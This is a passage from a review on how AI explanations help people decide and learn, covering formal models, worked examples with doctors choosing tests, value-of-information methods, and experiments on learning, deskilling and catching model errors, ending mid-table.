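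Learning is easier when the human's and the AI's confidence are aligned, meaning that the chance that the correct answer is yes never falls when either confidence rises. The best rule then sets a threshold for each level of human confidence and says yes when the AI's confidence is above it. In one dataset, people's confidence has 4 levels and the AI's has 13, so a learner has to find 4 thresholds instead of 52 separate answers. The regret falls to the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,T\log T}$, which no longer depends on how finely the AI reports its confidence. An explanation could therefore help by conveying only the form of the rule, with people learning the thresholds from experience.

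The experiments replayed recorded human judgments from a card game and four other tasks, such as spotting sarcasm. Algorithms that looked for thresholds learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except in a task about predicting incomes from census data, where the chance of a yes did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Because the learners were algorithms, the results are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how fast people solve it. The analysis also assumes that the AI stays the same and that the right answer always becomes known, but a lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant would default only if it grants the loan.

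### A doctor who learns the task

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models what people learn about the task. An algorithm chooses which features a person sees, for example by choosing which tests a doctor should order. The person then makes the prediction, without any explanation from the algorithm.

The true outcome is a weighted sum of the test results, $y=c+\sum_i \beta_i x_i$. The results are independent of one another and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a test with a larger coefficient $\beta_i$ is more informative. The doctor has their own coefficients $h_i$, which may be wrong, and treats any test they have not seen as average. If the doctor knows the constant $c$ and sees the set of tests $A$, their expected squared error is

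$$L(A,h)=\sum_{i\notin A}\beta_i^2+\sum_{i\in A}(\beta_i-h_i)^2$$

Leaving out a test adds its full predictive value, $\beta_i^2$, to the doctor's loss, while showing it adds the square of the doctor's error about its coefficient, $(\beta_i-h_i)^2$. Showing a test therefore helps only if $(\beta_i-h_i)^2<\beta_i^2$. For a positive coefficient, this means that $h_i$ lies between 0 and $2\beta_i$, so a doctor who gives a test more than twice its proper weight would do better without it.

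As a result, the most informative test may be one that the doctor misreads. The authors call this tradeoff "informativeness vs. divergence." They suggest that weather apps face the same problem. Many show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

The doctor learns by using tests. After $m$ uses of a test, the doctor's squared error about its coefficient is $\varphi(m)$ times its initial value, where $\varphi$ starts at 1 and falls toward 0. The algorithm minimizes $\sum_t \delta^t L(A_t,h_t)$, so a larger $\delta$ gives later decisions more weight. This creates a second tradeoff, "fixed vs. growth mindset", in which the algorithm can either choose tests that suit what the doctor knows now or accept worse predictions for a while so that the doctor learns to use better tests.

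The solution turns out to be simple. The authors prove that some best plan shows the same set of tests every time. Roughly, if a test is worth teaching, it is best to start at once, because the benefits then last longest. If it is not worth teaching today, waiting does not change that, since the doctor learns about a test only by using it. Showing test $i$ every time beats never showing it when

$$\frac{\beta_i^2}{1-\delta}\;>\;(\beta_i-h_{i,0})^2\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\varphi(t)$$

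The left side is what the test would be worth over time to a doctor who understood it, and the right side is the total loss from the doctor's mistakes while learning. If the number of tests is limited, the algorithm picks those with the largest difference between the two sides. As $\delta$ rises or the doctor learns faster, the best set becomes more informative or stays the same. Once $\delta$ is close enough to 1, the best set is the most informative one the limit allows.

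The algorithm requires the true coefficients, the doctor's beliefs and the speed of learning. But because it only selects tests, an error in any of these inputs matters only if it changes the selection. Misjudging the speed of learning does the most harm when the doctor's initial beliefs are badly wrong.

### The three tests

In the authors' example, a doctor can use up to three tests.

| Test | True coefficient | Doctor's coefficient | Loss if not shown | Loss if shown |
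|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, showing tests 2 and 3 is best, with a loss of 0.0925. Showing all three tests gives a loss of 0.2525 because the doctor relies far too heavily on test 1. That is worse than showing no tests, which gives a loss of 0.14.

Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's true coefficient after using it once. If the algorithm keeps showing tests 2 and 3, the loss is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that, since the doctor never learns about test 1. If it shows all three, the loss is 0.2525 for the first patient and 0 from then on. After two patients, the totals are 0.1825 and 0.2525. After three, they are 0.2725 and 0.2525, so with equal weight on every patient, teaching wins from the third decision on. With an endless series of patients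 and discounting, teaching wins when

$$0.0925+0.09\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}>0.2525$$

which means $\delta>0.64$.

When the doctor learns more slowly, it takes more decisions or a higher $\delta$ for teaching to be the better choice. If each use of a test removed only a tenth of the doctor's error about its coefficient, teaching would be better from the fourteenth decision on, or for $\delta$ above about 0.90.

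### Adding an explanation

Suppose an explanation states the three true coefficients before the first patient, and the doctor believes it and can apply it. This extends the model of Noti and colleagues, who study only the choice of features. The doctor can now use all three tests without error, so the loss is 0 from the start. The explanation is worth 0.0925 to this doctor in a single decision, but 0 to the ideal agent, who already knew the coefficients.

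Over several decisions, an explanation's value depends on what would have happened without it. The table gives undiscounted totals for the doctor who learns each test by using it once.

| Decisions | Loss with tests 2 and 3 | Loss with all three tests | Value of the explanation over the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 | 0.1825 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
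| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |

Compared with always showing tests 2 and 3, the explanation is worth 0.9025 over ten decisions, plus 0.09 for each further patient. Compared with showing all three tests, it is worth only 0.2525, the loss it prevents on the first patient, however many patients follow, because the doctor would have learned the same thing from experience. The slower learner takes longer to learn this from experience, so the explanation's total value is higher, with a limit of about 1.33.

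The value of the explanation also depends on which tests the algorithm shows. If it kept showing only tests 2 and 3, the doctor would have no use for the coefficient of test 1. The explanation would then prevent only the loss of 0.0025 from misreading test 3 once.

These amounts are predictions of behavioral value for a doctor who is wrongly certain that test 1 has a coefficient of 0.8. They are not information gain, because this doctor is not an ideal agent. For the same reason, an additional test can do harm here, which can't happen to an ideal agent.

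With a small change to the example, the benefit becomes information gain. Suppose another doctor knows the coefficients of tests 2 and 3, thinks test 1's is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and so uses the average, 0.55. This doctor's expected loss is 0.365 without test 1 and $0.25^2=0.0625$ with it, so seeing the test helps. An explanation that states the coefficient removes the remaining 0.0625. To count this as ordinary information gain, the decision problem must be expanded to treat the coefficient as part of the unknown state.

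How that gain adds up over many patients depends on whether the doctor sees their outcomes. If the doctor sees the first patient's outcome, they can work out the coefficient from it, so the explanation is worth 0.0625 in total. If the doctor never sees any outcomes, the explanation is worth 0.0625 for every patient, or 0.625 over ten.

### When test results are correlated

Real test results are rarely independent, but the simple solution requires them to be. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, let the doctor estimate unseen test results from the ones they have. In their example, an AI always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures to a doctor learning to diagnose pneumonia. The doctor never sees oxygen readings alongside outcomes, so they never learn how much those readings matter. They still estimate the oxygen level from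 the X-ray and culture, but give that estimate the wrong weight in the diagnosis.

The authors prove that showing the same tests every time can now be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. The best plan first varies the tests so that the doctor learns more of the coefficients, then settles on a fixed set. Finding the best plan is also much harder. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

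They solve one small case exactly. Two tests are equally important, the algorithm can show one per patient, and the doctor at first gives no weight to either. Each use of a test divides the doctor's error about its coefficient by $\alpha$. Alternating between the tests beats sticking with one when their correlation exceeds

$$\rho^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta/\alpha^{2}}}$$

With $\alpha=1.1$, the correlation needed to make variety worthwhile falls from about 0.71 at $\delta=0.85$ to about 0.23 at $\delta=0.99$, because a higher $\delta$ gives the future more weight.

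In simulations with two tests and randomly chosen coefficients, the loss under the best plan was 93 percent of the loss under the best fixed choice at a correlation of 0.5, and 53 percent at 0.99. At 0.99, always showing the same test therefore nearly doubled the loss. Fixed choices did worse when the simulated doctor learned faster, because the doctor then learned more from a short period of variety.

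Correlation also changes what an explanation could do. With independent tests, the coefficient of a test that the doctor never sees is useless to them. With correlated tests, it corrects the weight that they put on their estimate of the missing result. Suppose the doctor sees only test 1 of two. Apart from random noise in the outcome, the loss in Guan and colleagues' model is

$$\big[(\beta_1-h_1)+\rho(\beta_2-h_2)\big]^2+\beta_2^2(1-\rho^2)$$

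Stating both coefficients would reduce the first term to zero without a period of varied tests. It would leave the second term, which comes from the part of test 2 that cannot be predicted from test 1. This is also an extension of the paper, in which the simulated doctor learns a test's coefficient only by seeing that test.

### Standard tools for counting future decisions

Other fields already value information by the number of decisions it will serve. One example is the knowledge gradient, a rule for repeated choices between uncertain options. As Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) describe it in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, the rule estimates how much one more observation would improve the next choice and multiplies this by the number of decisions that remain. With $s$ decisions left, counting the current one, and no discounting,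 the multiplier is $s-1$. For an endless series with discount factor $\delta$, it is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is 9 for $\delta=0.9$ and 99 for $\delta=0.99$.

The shortcut can miss lessons that take several observations to learn. Imagine a doctor who is right 75 percent of the time and is trying out a new tool. The doctor's starting estimate of the tool's accuracy is equivalent to two correct answers out of four. One more correct answer would raise the estimate to three out of five, and the doctor would still do better to rely on their own judgment. The shortcut therefore gives that observation a value of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a thousand future patients. But five correct answers in a row would raise the estimate to seven out of nine and change the choice. Edwards and colleagues show that errors of this kind can lead the shortcut to pick an option that is worse than another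 both for immediate reward and for learning. An evaluator who scored each explanation in a series separately could undervalue the series in the same way.

Health economists use a similar calculation to decide whether a treatment needs more research. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, point out that a decision-maker who cares only about average results should pick the treatment that looks best today, however uncertain the evidence. The uncertainty matters for a separate decision, which is whether to gather evidence for later choices. The expected value of sample information measures what a planned study would add. Analysts calculate it like the value of a signal in the rational agent benchmark, with treatments as the actions and the study's data as the signal. They then multiply this value per patient by the number of patients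 whose treatment the study could affect. In its simplest form, which *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design of Group Sequential Clinical Trials* uses, that number is the patients per year times the years for which the decision matters. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, also discounts later years:

$$P=\sum_{z=0}^{Z}\frac{P_z}{(1+r)^z}$$

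Here $P_z$ is the number of patients in year $z$, $r$ is the yearly discount rate and $Z$ is the horizon. Subtracting the cost of the study gives the study's expected net benefit.

This method could also be applied to explanations, with the explanation taking the place of the study. In health economics, *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) argues that patients treated before a trial's results are available should not count among those who benefit from it. Similarly, an explanation that takes a doctor fifty cases to understand does little for the first fifty patients.

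### Does the horizon decide the answer?

A critic could object that an evaluator can get almost any answer by choosing the horizon and the discount rate. Health economists have faced this problem. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, the maximum value of a further trial was between £37 million and £170 million, depending on how much the health service would pay for a given gain in health. Cutting the horizon from ten years to two reduced the range to £8 million to £36 million. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, call the horizons that analysts use "seemingly arbitrary". Vervaart reports that horizons of 5 to 15 years are usual, and recommends testing how much the result depends on them.

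One response is to estimate the horizon. *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England* fitted a statistical model to 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007 and estimated a mean lifetime of 57 years, far longer than usually assumed. Philips and colleagues go further and model the changes that a horizon stands in for, such as new treatments, prices and evidence, though they acknowledge that this is difficult.

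Noti and colleagues note that the discount factor $\delta$ can also stand for the probability that there will be another decision. Evaluators of AI explanations can check this probability. The threshold of 0.64 then means that a doctor expects to make about 2.8 decisions in all, and the slow learner's threshold means about ten. Most doctors who use a system regularly would exceed both thresholds.

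Ordinary time preference hardly matters on this scale. For a doctor with 1,000 such patients a year, a yearly discount rate of 3.5 percent implies a discount factor of about 0.99997 per patient. The chance that the lesson stops applying shortens the horizon much more. If a hospital replaced its model every two years on average, a lesson about that model's reliability would last for about 2,000 of the doctor's patients, while a lesson about the tests could last for a career.

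Even then, the number of decisions counted may matter less than what the explanation is compared with. Over 2,000 undiscounted decisions, stating the coefficients in the three-test example is worth about 180 if the doctor would otherwise see only tests 2 and 3, but 0.2525 if the doctor would otherwise see all three and learn from the first patient. The objection is therefore strongest where people would not learn the lesson without the explanation, because if they would, counting more decisions soon adds nothing. In the model, doctors learn from use, and only experiments can show how far real people do.

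## What experiments show about learning from AI explanations

Most experiments on AI assistance measure how well people decide while the AI is helping them, and average their scores over one short session. This average cannot show whether people improve during the session, or whether they could decide well later without the AI.

### Feedback in past experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to look for synergy, which occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In one study they describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people helped by the AI with 69 percent. The AI's help made people more accurate, but synergy was negative because the AI did better alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent,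 the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, so synergy was positive.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}}-\bar{x}_{\text{best alone}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average score, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. The overall estimate was −0.23, so people with an AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. They did better than people without an AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

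Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that these experiments gave people little chance to learn, so they re-examined the 74 studies that reported them. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

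| Results | Number | Estimated g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. When people saw explanations, feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 in synergy, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

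The comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had higher synergy for some other reason, such as an easier task. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for another recorded characteristic of the studies, and the direction stayed the same, but unrecorded characteristics could still explain the difference. The 0.60 is also an estimate of what feedback adds to explanations. Estimating what explanations add to feedback would require comparing results with and without explanations among the 98 that had feedback, and only 24 of those had explanations.

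Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomized both explanations and outcome feedback. Their 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI gave no explanation, a general explanation of which variables mattered, or an explanation for the particular couple. In half of the conditions, participants also learned the real outcome after each answer. Neither explanations nor feedback improved accuracy much. Feedback made people rely on the AI more, but it also led some to move their predictions past the AI's and others to move theirs away from it. Because participants revised predictions about the same couples and never went on to judge new ones alone, the experiment can't show whether they learned anything lasting.

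### Testing people after the AI is gone

A withdrawal test measures learning more directly. Participants work with the AI for a while, then lose access to it and decide new cases alone. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used this test with questions about food. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, first in a pre-test, then with some form of help, and finally in a post-test.

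Each of the three experiments used a different form of AI help and also included two conditions without AI. Participants in both of these conditions found out whether their answer was right, and in one they then read an explanation. The table shows how much participants learned, roughly as a share of the improvement still possible after the pre-test.

| Form of AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning with feedback only | Learning with feedback and explanation |
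|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of AI help improved decisions at the time. But people who saw a recommendation learned no more than people who only found out whether they were right, even when they had to answer before seeing it. People who saw the explanation alone did learn, and a replication confirmed this. Gajos and Mamykina think these people learned because they had to work out which answer the explanation supported. The layout may also have contributed, since green arrows pointed to the explanation in this version and to the recommended answer in the others.

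The last two columns show the results of a randomized test of what explanations add to outcome feedback. Explanations raised the learning score in every experiment, by 0.14 to 0.20. However, they stated facts about food, while a heat map over an X-ray doesn't state facts about disease, and participants did not think the explanations came from an AI. The median participant finished the first experiment in about six minutes, so the test shows what people remembered for a few minutes.

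The content of an explanation matters too. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of pilates. A contrastive explanation starts from the answer most people would give, resistance training, and explains only that pilates is better because it does more for flexibility.

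After 14 tasks with the AI, participants did five without it. Those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47 percent right, while those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39 percent and people who never had the AI got 32 percent. While the AI was available, the first two groups had done about equally well, at 56 and 58 percent. Someone who measured only assisted decisions would have concluded that the type of explanation didn't matter.

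The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is sound, because both groups received the same recommendations. The comparison with the group that had no AI is weaker. The researchers removed participants who scored below 20 percent or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI, which may have made those groups look better. The difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not statistically significant. No group saw recommendations without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have learned from the recommendations alone.

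### Novices learning to read lung scans

The most realistic withdrawal tests come from a large teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees with little experience of radiology to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. After a lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In some workshops, each scan came with an AI's outline of the nodule (a small lump in the lung), its estimated probability of cancer, and seven measured features such as the nodule's volume. The trainees then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant, with or without the AI. The AI alone classified 25 of them correctly.

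The first experiment separately randomized AI assistance in the workshop and during the classification task, with 84 trainees in each of four groups. The second had three groups of 80 and scored only the last 15 scans, which everyone classified alone. One group saw a reduced display in the workshop that showed the outline and the probability but not the measured features. Another had no AI in the workshop but had the full display for the first 15 scans.

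| Experiment | AI before the unaided scans | Unaided accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.678 | |
| 1 | Full display in workshop | 0.710 | 0.032 (0.002 to 0.063) |
| 2 | None | 0.778 | |
| 2 | Reduced display in workshop | 0.824 | 0.047 (0.007 to 0.086) |
| 2 | Full display on first 15 scans | 0.877 | 0.099 (0.060 to 0.138) |

Training with the full display led to about one more correct diagnosis in 30 scans, with an interval from almost none to about two. Training with the AI helped more when trainees still had it while classifying. Their accuracy averaged 0.813, compared with 0.755 for trainees who had the AI only while classifying. The first group agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but both groups disagreed with it about equally often when it was wrong by the usual standard, which counts a probability above one half as a diagnosis of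 cancer.

Comparing the workshop displays across the two experiments does not show that the measured features added a benefit. He and colleagues describe the reduced display, used in the second experiment, as having a smaller effect than the full one, but it raised raw accuracy by more (0.047 against 0.032). Their confidence-weighted score, which rewards people for being sure when they are right, rose by fewer points with the reduced display (12.8 against 20.5). However, the second experiment scored half as many scans, so the gain per scan was again larger with the reduced display.

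These figures don't show that the features were useless, because the experiments differed in other ways. The two groups without AI had the same training, yet one scored 0.678 and the other 0.778, a gap about three times the gain from the full display. The trainees were different people, and the second experiment scored a different set of scans, after 15 scans of practice. Even ignoring these differences, the reported standard errors imply that the full display's gain minus the reduced display's gain could be anywhere from about −0.056 to 0.026. A single experiment that randomly assigned trainees to the full or the reduced display would have kept the scans and the amount of practice the same, leaving only chance differences between the groups.

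Even that would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction, since an outline around the nodule shows which part of the scan the AI is judging. The experiment would also need a group that saw only the probability. Training with the full display brought trainees' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, while training with the reduced display did not. This hints that the features matter, but it is also a comparison across experiments.

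The largest gain came when trainees used the full display on real cases and then had it taken away. The display showed the AI's answer and explanation together, the same combination that taught people nothing in the nutrition experiments. He and colleagues point out that the scan stayed visible, so trainees could compare it with the AI's output, and that the best performers won money. Visibility alone can't account for the difference, because the meals were visible in the nutrition experiments too. The amount of practice might explain it, since the trainees used the AI on 15 scans that all called for the same skill, whereas the food questions offered help with each fact only once.

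Hospitals often combine several doctors' judgments. He and colleagues also tested simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. Workshop training with the full display raised committee accuracy from 0.705 to 0.733, slightly less than it raised individual accuracy, because committee members' mistakes overlapped more. Using the AI on the first 15 scans raised committee accuracy on the rest from 0.821 to 0.932, and members' mistakes overlapped less.

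### Explanations that did not teach

A heat map can be wrong about the model, and people may not notice. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such errors matter when people are learning about an AI rather than about a task. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes based on a peak or a valley in one short stretch of the line. A heat map was meant to show that stretch. The highlighted region overlapped with the right stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback and then for 20 without.

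During the feedback trials, only the group with fully correct heat maps rose above chance. On the later trials, the groups averaged 69, 62.5, 54 and 52.5 percent correct, where guessing would give 50. The group with 85 percent overlap was also above chance by then, and the evidence for a difference between it and the group with fully correct maps was inconclusive. Among people shown fully correct maps, 23 of 51 got at least 80 percent right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe what the AI was detecting.

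Every group saw heat maps, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heat map is worse than none. Later trials removed the feedback but kept the heat maps, so they did not test how people perform once the explanations are withdrawn. Spitzer and colleagues, whose work Baer and colleagues review, had people classify architectural styles with an AI and then tested them alone. They found that incorrect explanations had left people worse at the task.

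Even correct explanations may fail to teach if they are too long. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out about half of the possible locations, whatever its result. One group worked out the strategy from examples, a second read explanations written by large language models (LLMs) that the researchers had checked for errors, and a third read short explanations written by experts. All three groups received feedback while learning, then answered 15 new questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching a sorted list.

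Among the 144 people analyzed, scores did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the three topics. LLMs acting as judges had rated the LLM-written explanations above hand-crafted templates that had succeeded in earlier teaching experiments, so their ratings were a poor guide to what people would learn. The expert explanations helped with circuits among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. With only 40 to 62 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, because people here had both explanations and feedback, and the LLM-written explanations did not detectably improve their scores.

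Explanations might help more when people practice over several sessions, but there is little evidence on this. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played four sessions of a cooking game with an AI partner. Some received running explanations of what the partner was doing. This group tended to improve faster, but the explanations had no significant effect on performance.

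### Does assistance weaken skills?

AI assistance can also make people perform worse once it is removed. In a reading comprehension experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used an AI then worked without it on the final problems. They solved 76 percent of them and skipped more than people who had never had the AI, who solved 89 percent. In their review of this work, He and colleagues note that the losses were concentrated among people who had asked the AI for direct solutions.

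*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This difference is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. The study also found that users' scores with the AI overestimated how well they did afterward, which is a good reason not to treat assisted performance as a measure of skill.

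The best-known example from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After several clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. A loss of skill could explain the drop, but the study can't establish that it does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per procedure, did not fall significantly.

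None of these studies tested whether adding an explanation protects skill, but they do affect what an explanation should be compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who practice alone reach an unaided accuracy of 0.75, people who practice with an AI's predictions reach 0.70, and people who also see explanations reach 0.74. The group that saw explanations learned slightly less than the group that practiced alone. But a hospital that has already decided to use the AI would gain 0.04 in unaided accuracy by adding explanations.

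Preventing a loss may also be easier than producing a gain. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people relied less on a chatbot for answers when it prompted them to reflect on their own thinking. The paper describes a further challenge, which is to help them later perform better unaided than people without AI. The trainees at the Chinese hospital did perform better than that comparison group, but they still had to examine the scans their AI judged, whereas a chatbot can give a finished answer.

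### An experiment that would measure the value

To isolate what an explanation teaches, an experiment would give every participant the AI's predictions and randomize two other things separately: whether an explanation accompanies the prediction, and whether participants learn the correct answer afterward. Then the AI would go, and participants would decide new cases alone. Write $Y_{ef}$ for their average unaided score, where $e$ is 1 for groups that had explanations and 0 for the others, and $f$ does the same for feedback. The explanation's effect is

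$$Y_{10}-Y_{00}\ \text{ without feedback, and }\ Y_{11}-Y_{01}\ \text{ with feedback}$$

If the second difference is larger than the first, feedback makes explanations more useful, as the reanalysis of the 74 studies suggests. A fifth group that never has the AI would show whether assistance itself builds or weakens skill.

An unaided test measures only what people have learned about the task. What they have learned about the AI, such as when to distrust it, affects their decisions only when they use it again. A later block of trials should therefore show the AI's predictions again without the explanations, and include enough cases in which the AI is wrong. Repeating both tests after some weeks would show how quickly people forget what they learned. With scores from several dates, an evaluator could estimate the later terms in the value of repeated decisions instead of assuming them.

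Such an experiment has to be fairly large. If scores varied as much between people as they did in the first lung scan experiment, it would take about 105 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 between them. Detecting that feedback changes the explanation's effect by 0.03 would take about 210 people in each of the four main groups, or about 840 in total. Ahn and colleagues recruited more than that online to study the same two factors, so recruiting enough people is feasible for tasks that don't require medical trainees.

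## Using explanations to find model errors when conditions change

A model that did well in testing can fail in use because of a distribution shift, a change between the data its developers built or tested it on and the data it now receives. Test scores often don't reveal this risk. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so a model that relies on such a cue, which researchers call shortcut learning, does well on both. Explanations might let people see a shortcut that the test score doesn't reveal.

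People could use explanations for three tasks of this kind.

| Task | Who acts | What the explanation must reveal | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one wrong prediction | A user, such as a doctor | A reason to doubt this output | The user overrides it |
| Discovering a misleading cue | A developer or auditor | That the model depends on the cue | The developer retrains the model or withholds it |
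| Noticing that the data have changed | Whoever runs the system | That new cases differ from old ones in a way that matters | The operator pauses and retests the model |

Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis without learning why the model failed, and a developer can find a shortcut in a model that has not yet made a visible mistake.

### Rejecting one wrong prediction

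In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions.

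Seeing the model's formula did not help people catch its mistakes. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it far overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to that price than people who did not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared, but people who saw it still did no better than those who hadn't.

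Clinicians have similar trouble with heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. They then saw an AI's ratings for three possible diagnoses, and a random half also saw heat maps. Some ratings came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

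An accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps' benefit with biased models was 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures (95 percent interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians about four points below their unaided accuracy.

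More recent work has tried to separate better judgment from greater trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, an explanation, or both. Participants followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in 61.8 percent of trials with overall advice alone, 63.9 percent with an explanation added, and 66.9 percent with both the explanation and the separate advice. They would have scored 75 percent by always following the AI. The gain came from following the AI more often, and participants got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all groups, they overrode about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the incorrect advice.

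Some people may never look closely at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that they did not. Other people read an explanation and trust it too much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that users who considered an LLM's written reasoning helpful tended to conclude that its answer was correct. Two-sided explanations did better. Users rated them helpful in 72.4 percent of responses, and in those responses they had the highest accuracy and the least trust in wrong answers. This comparison is only suggestive, because it is limited to responses that users rated helpful, which may have involved easier questions.

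Professionals working with real data may gain nothing either. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues had three fraud analysts review an online retailer's transactions, 500 in each condition. The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The table shows five of the seven conditions.

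| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
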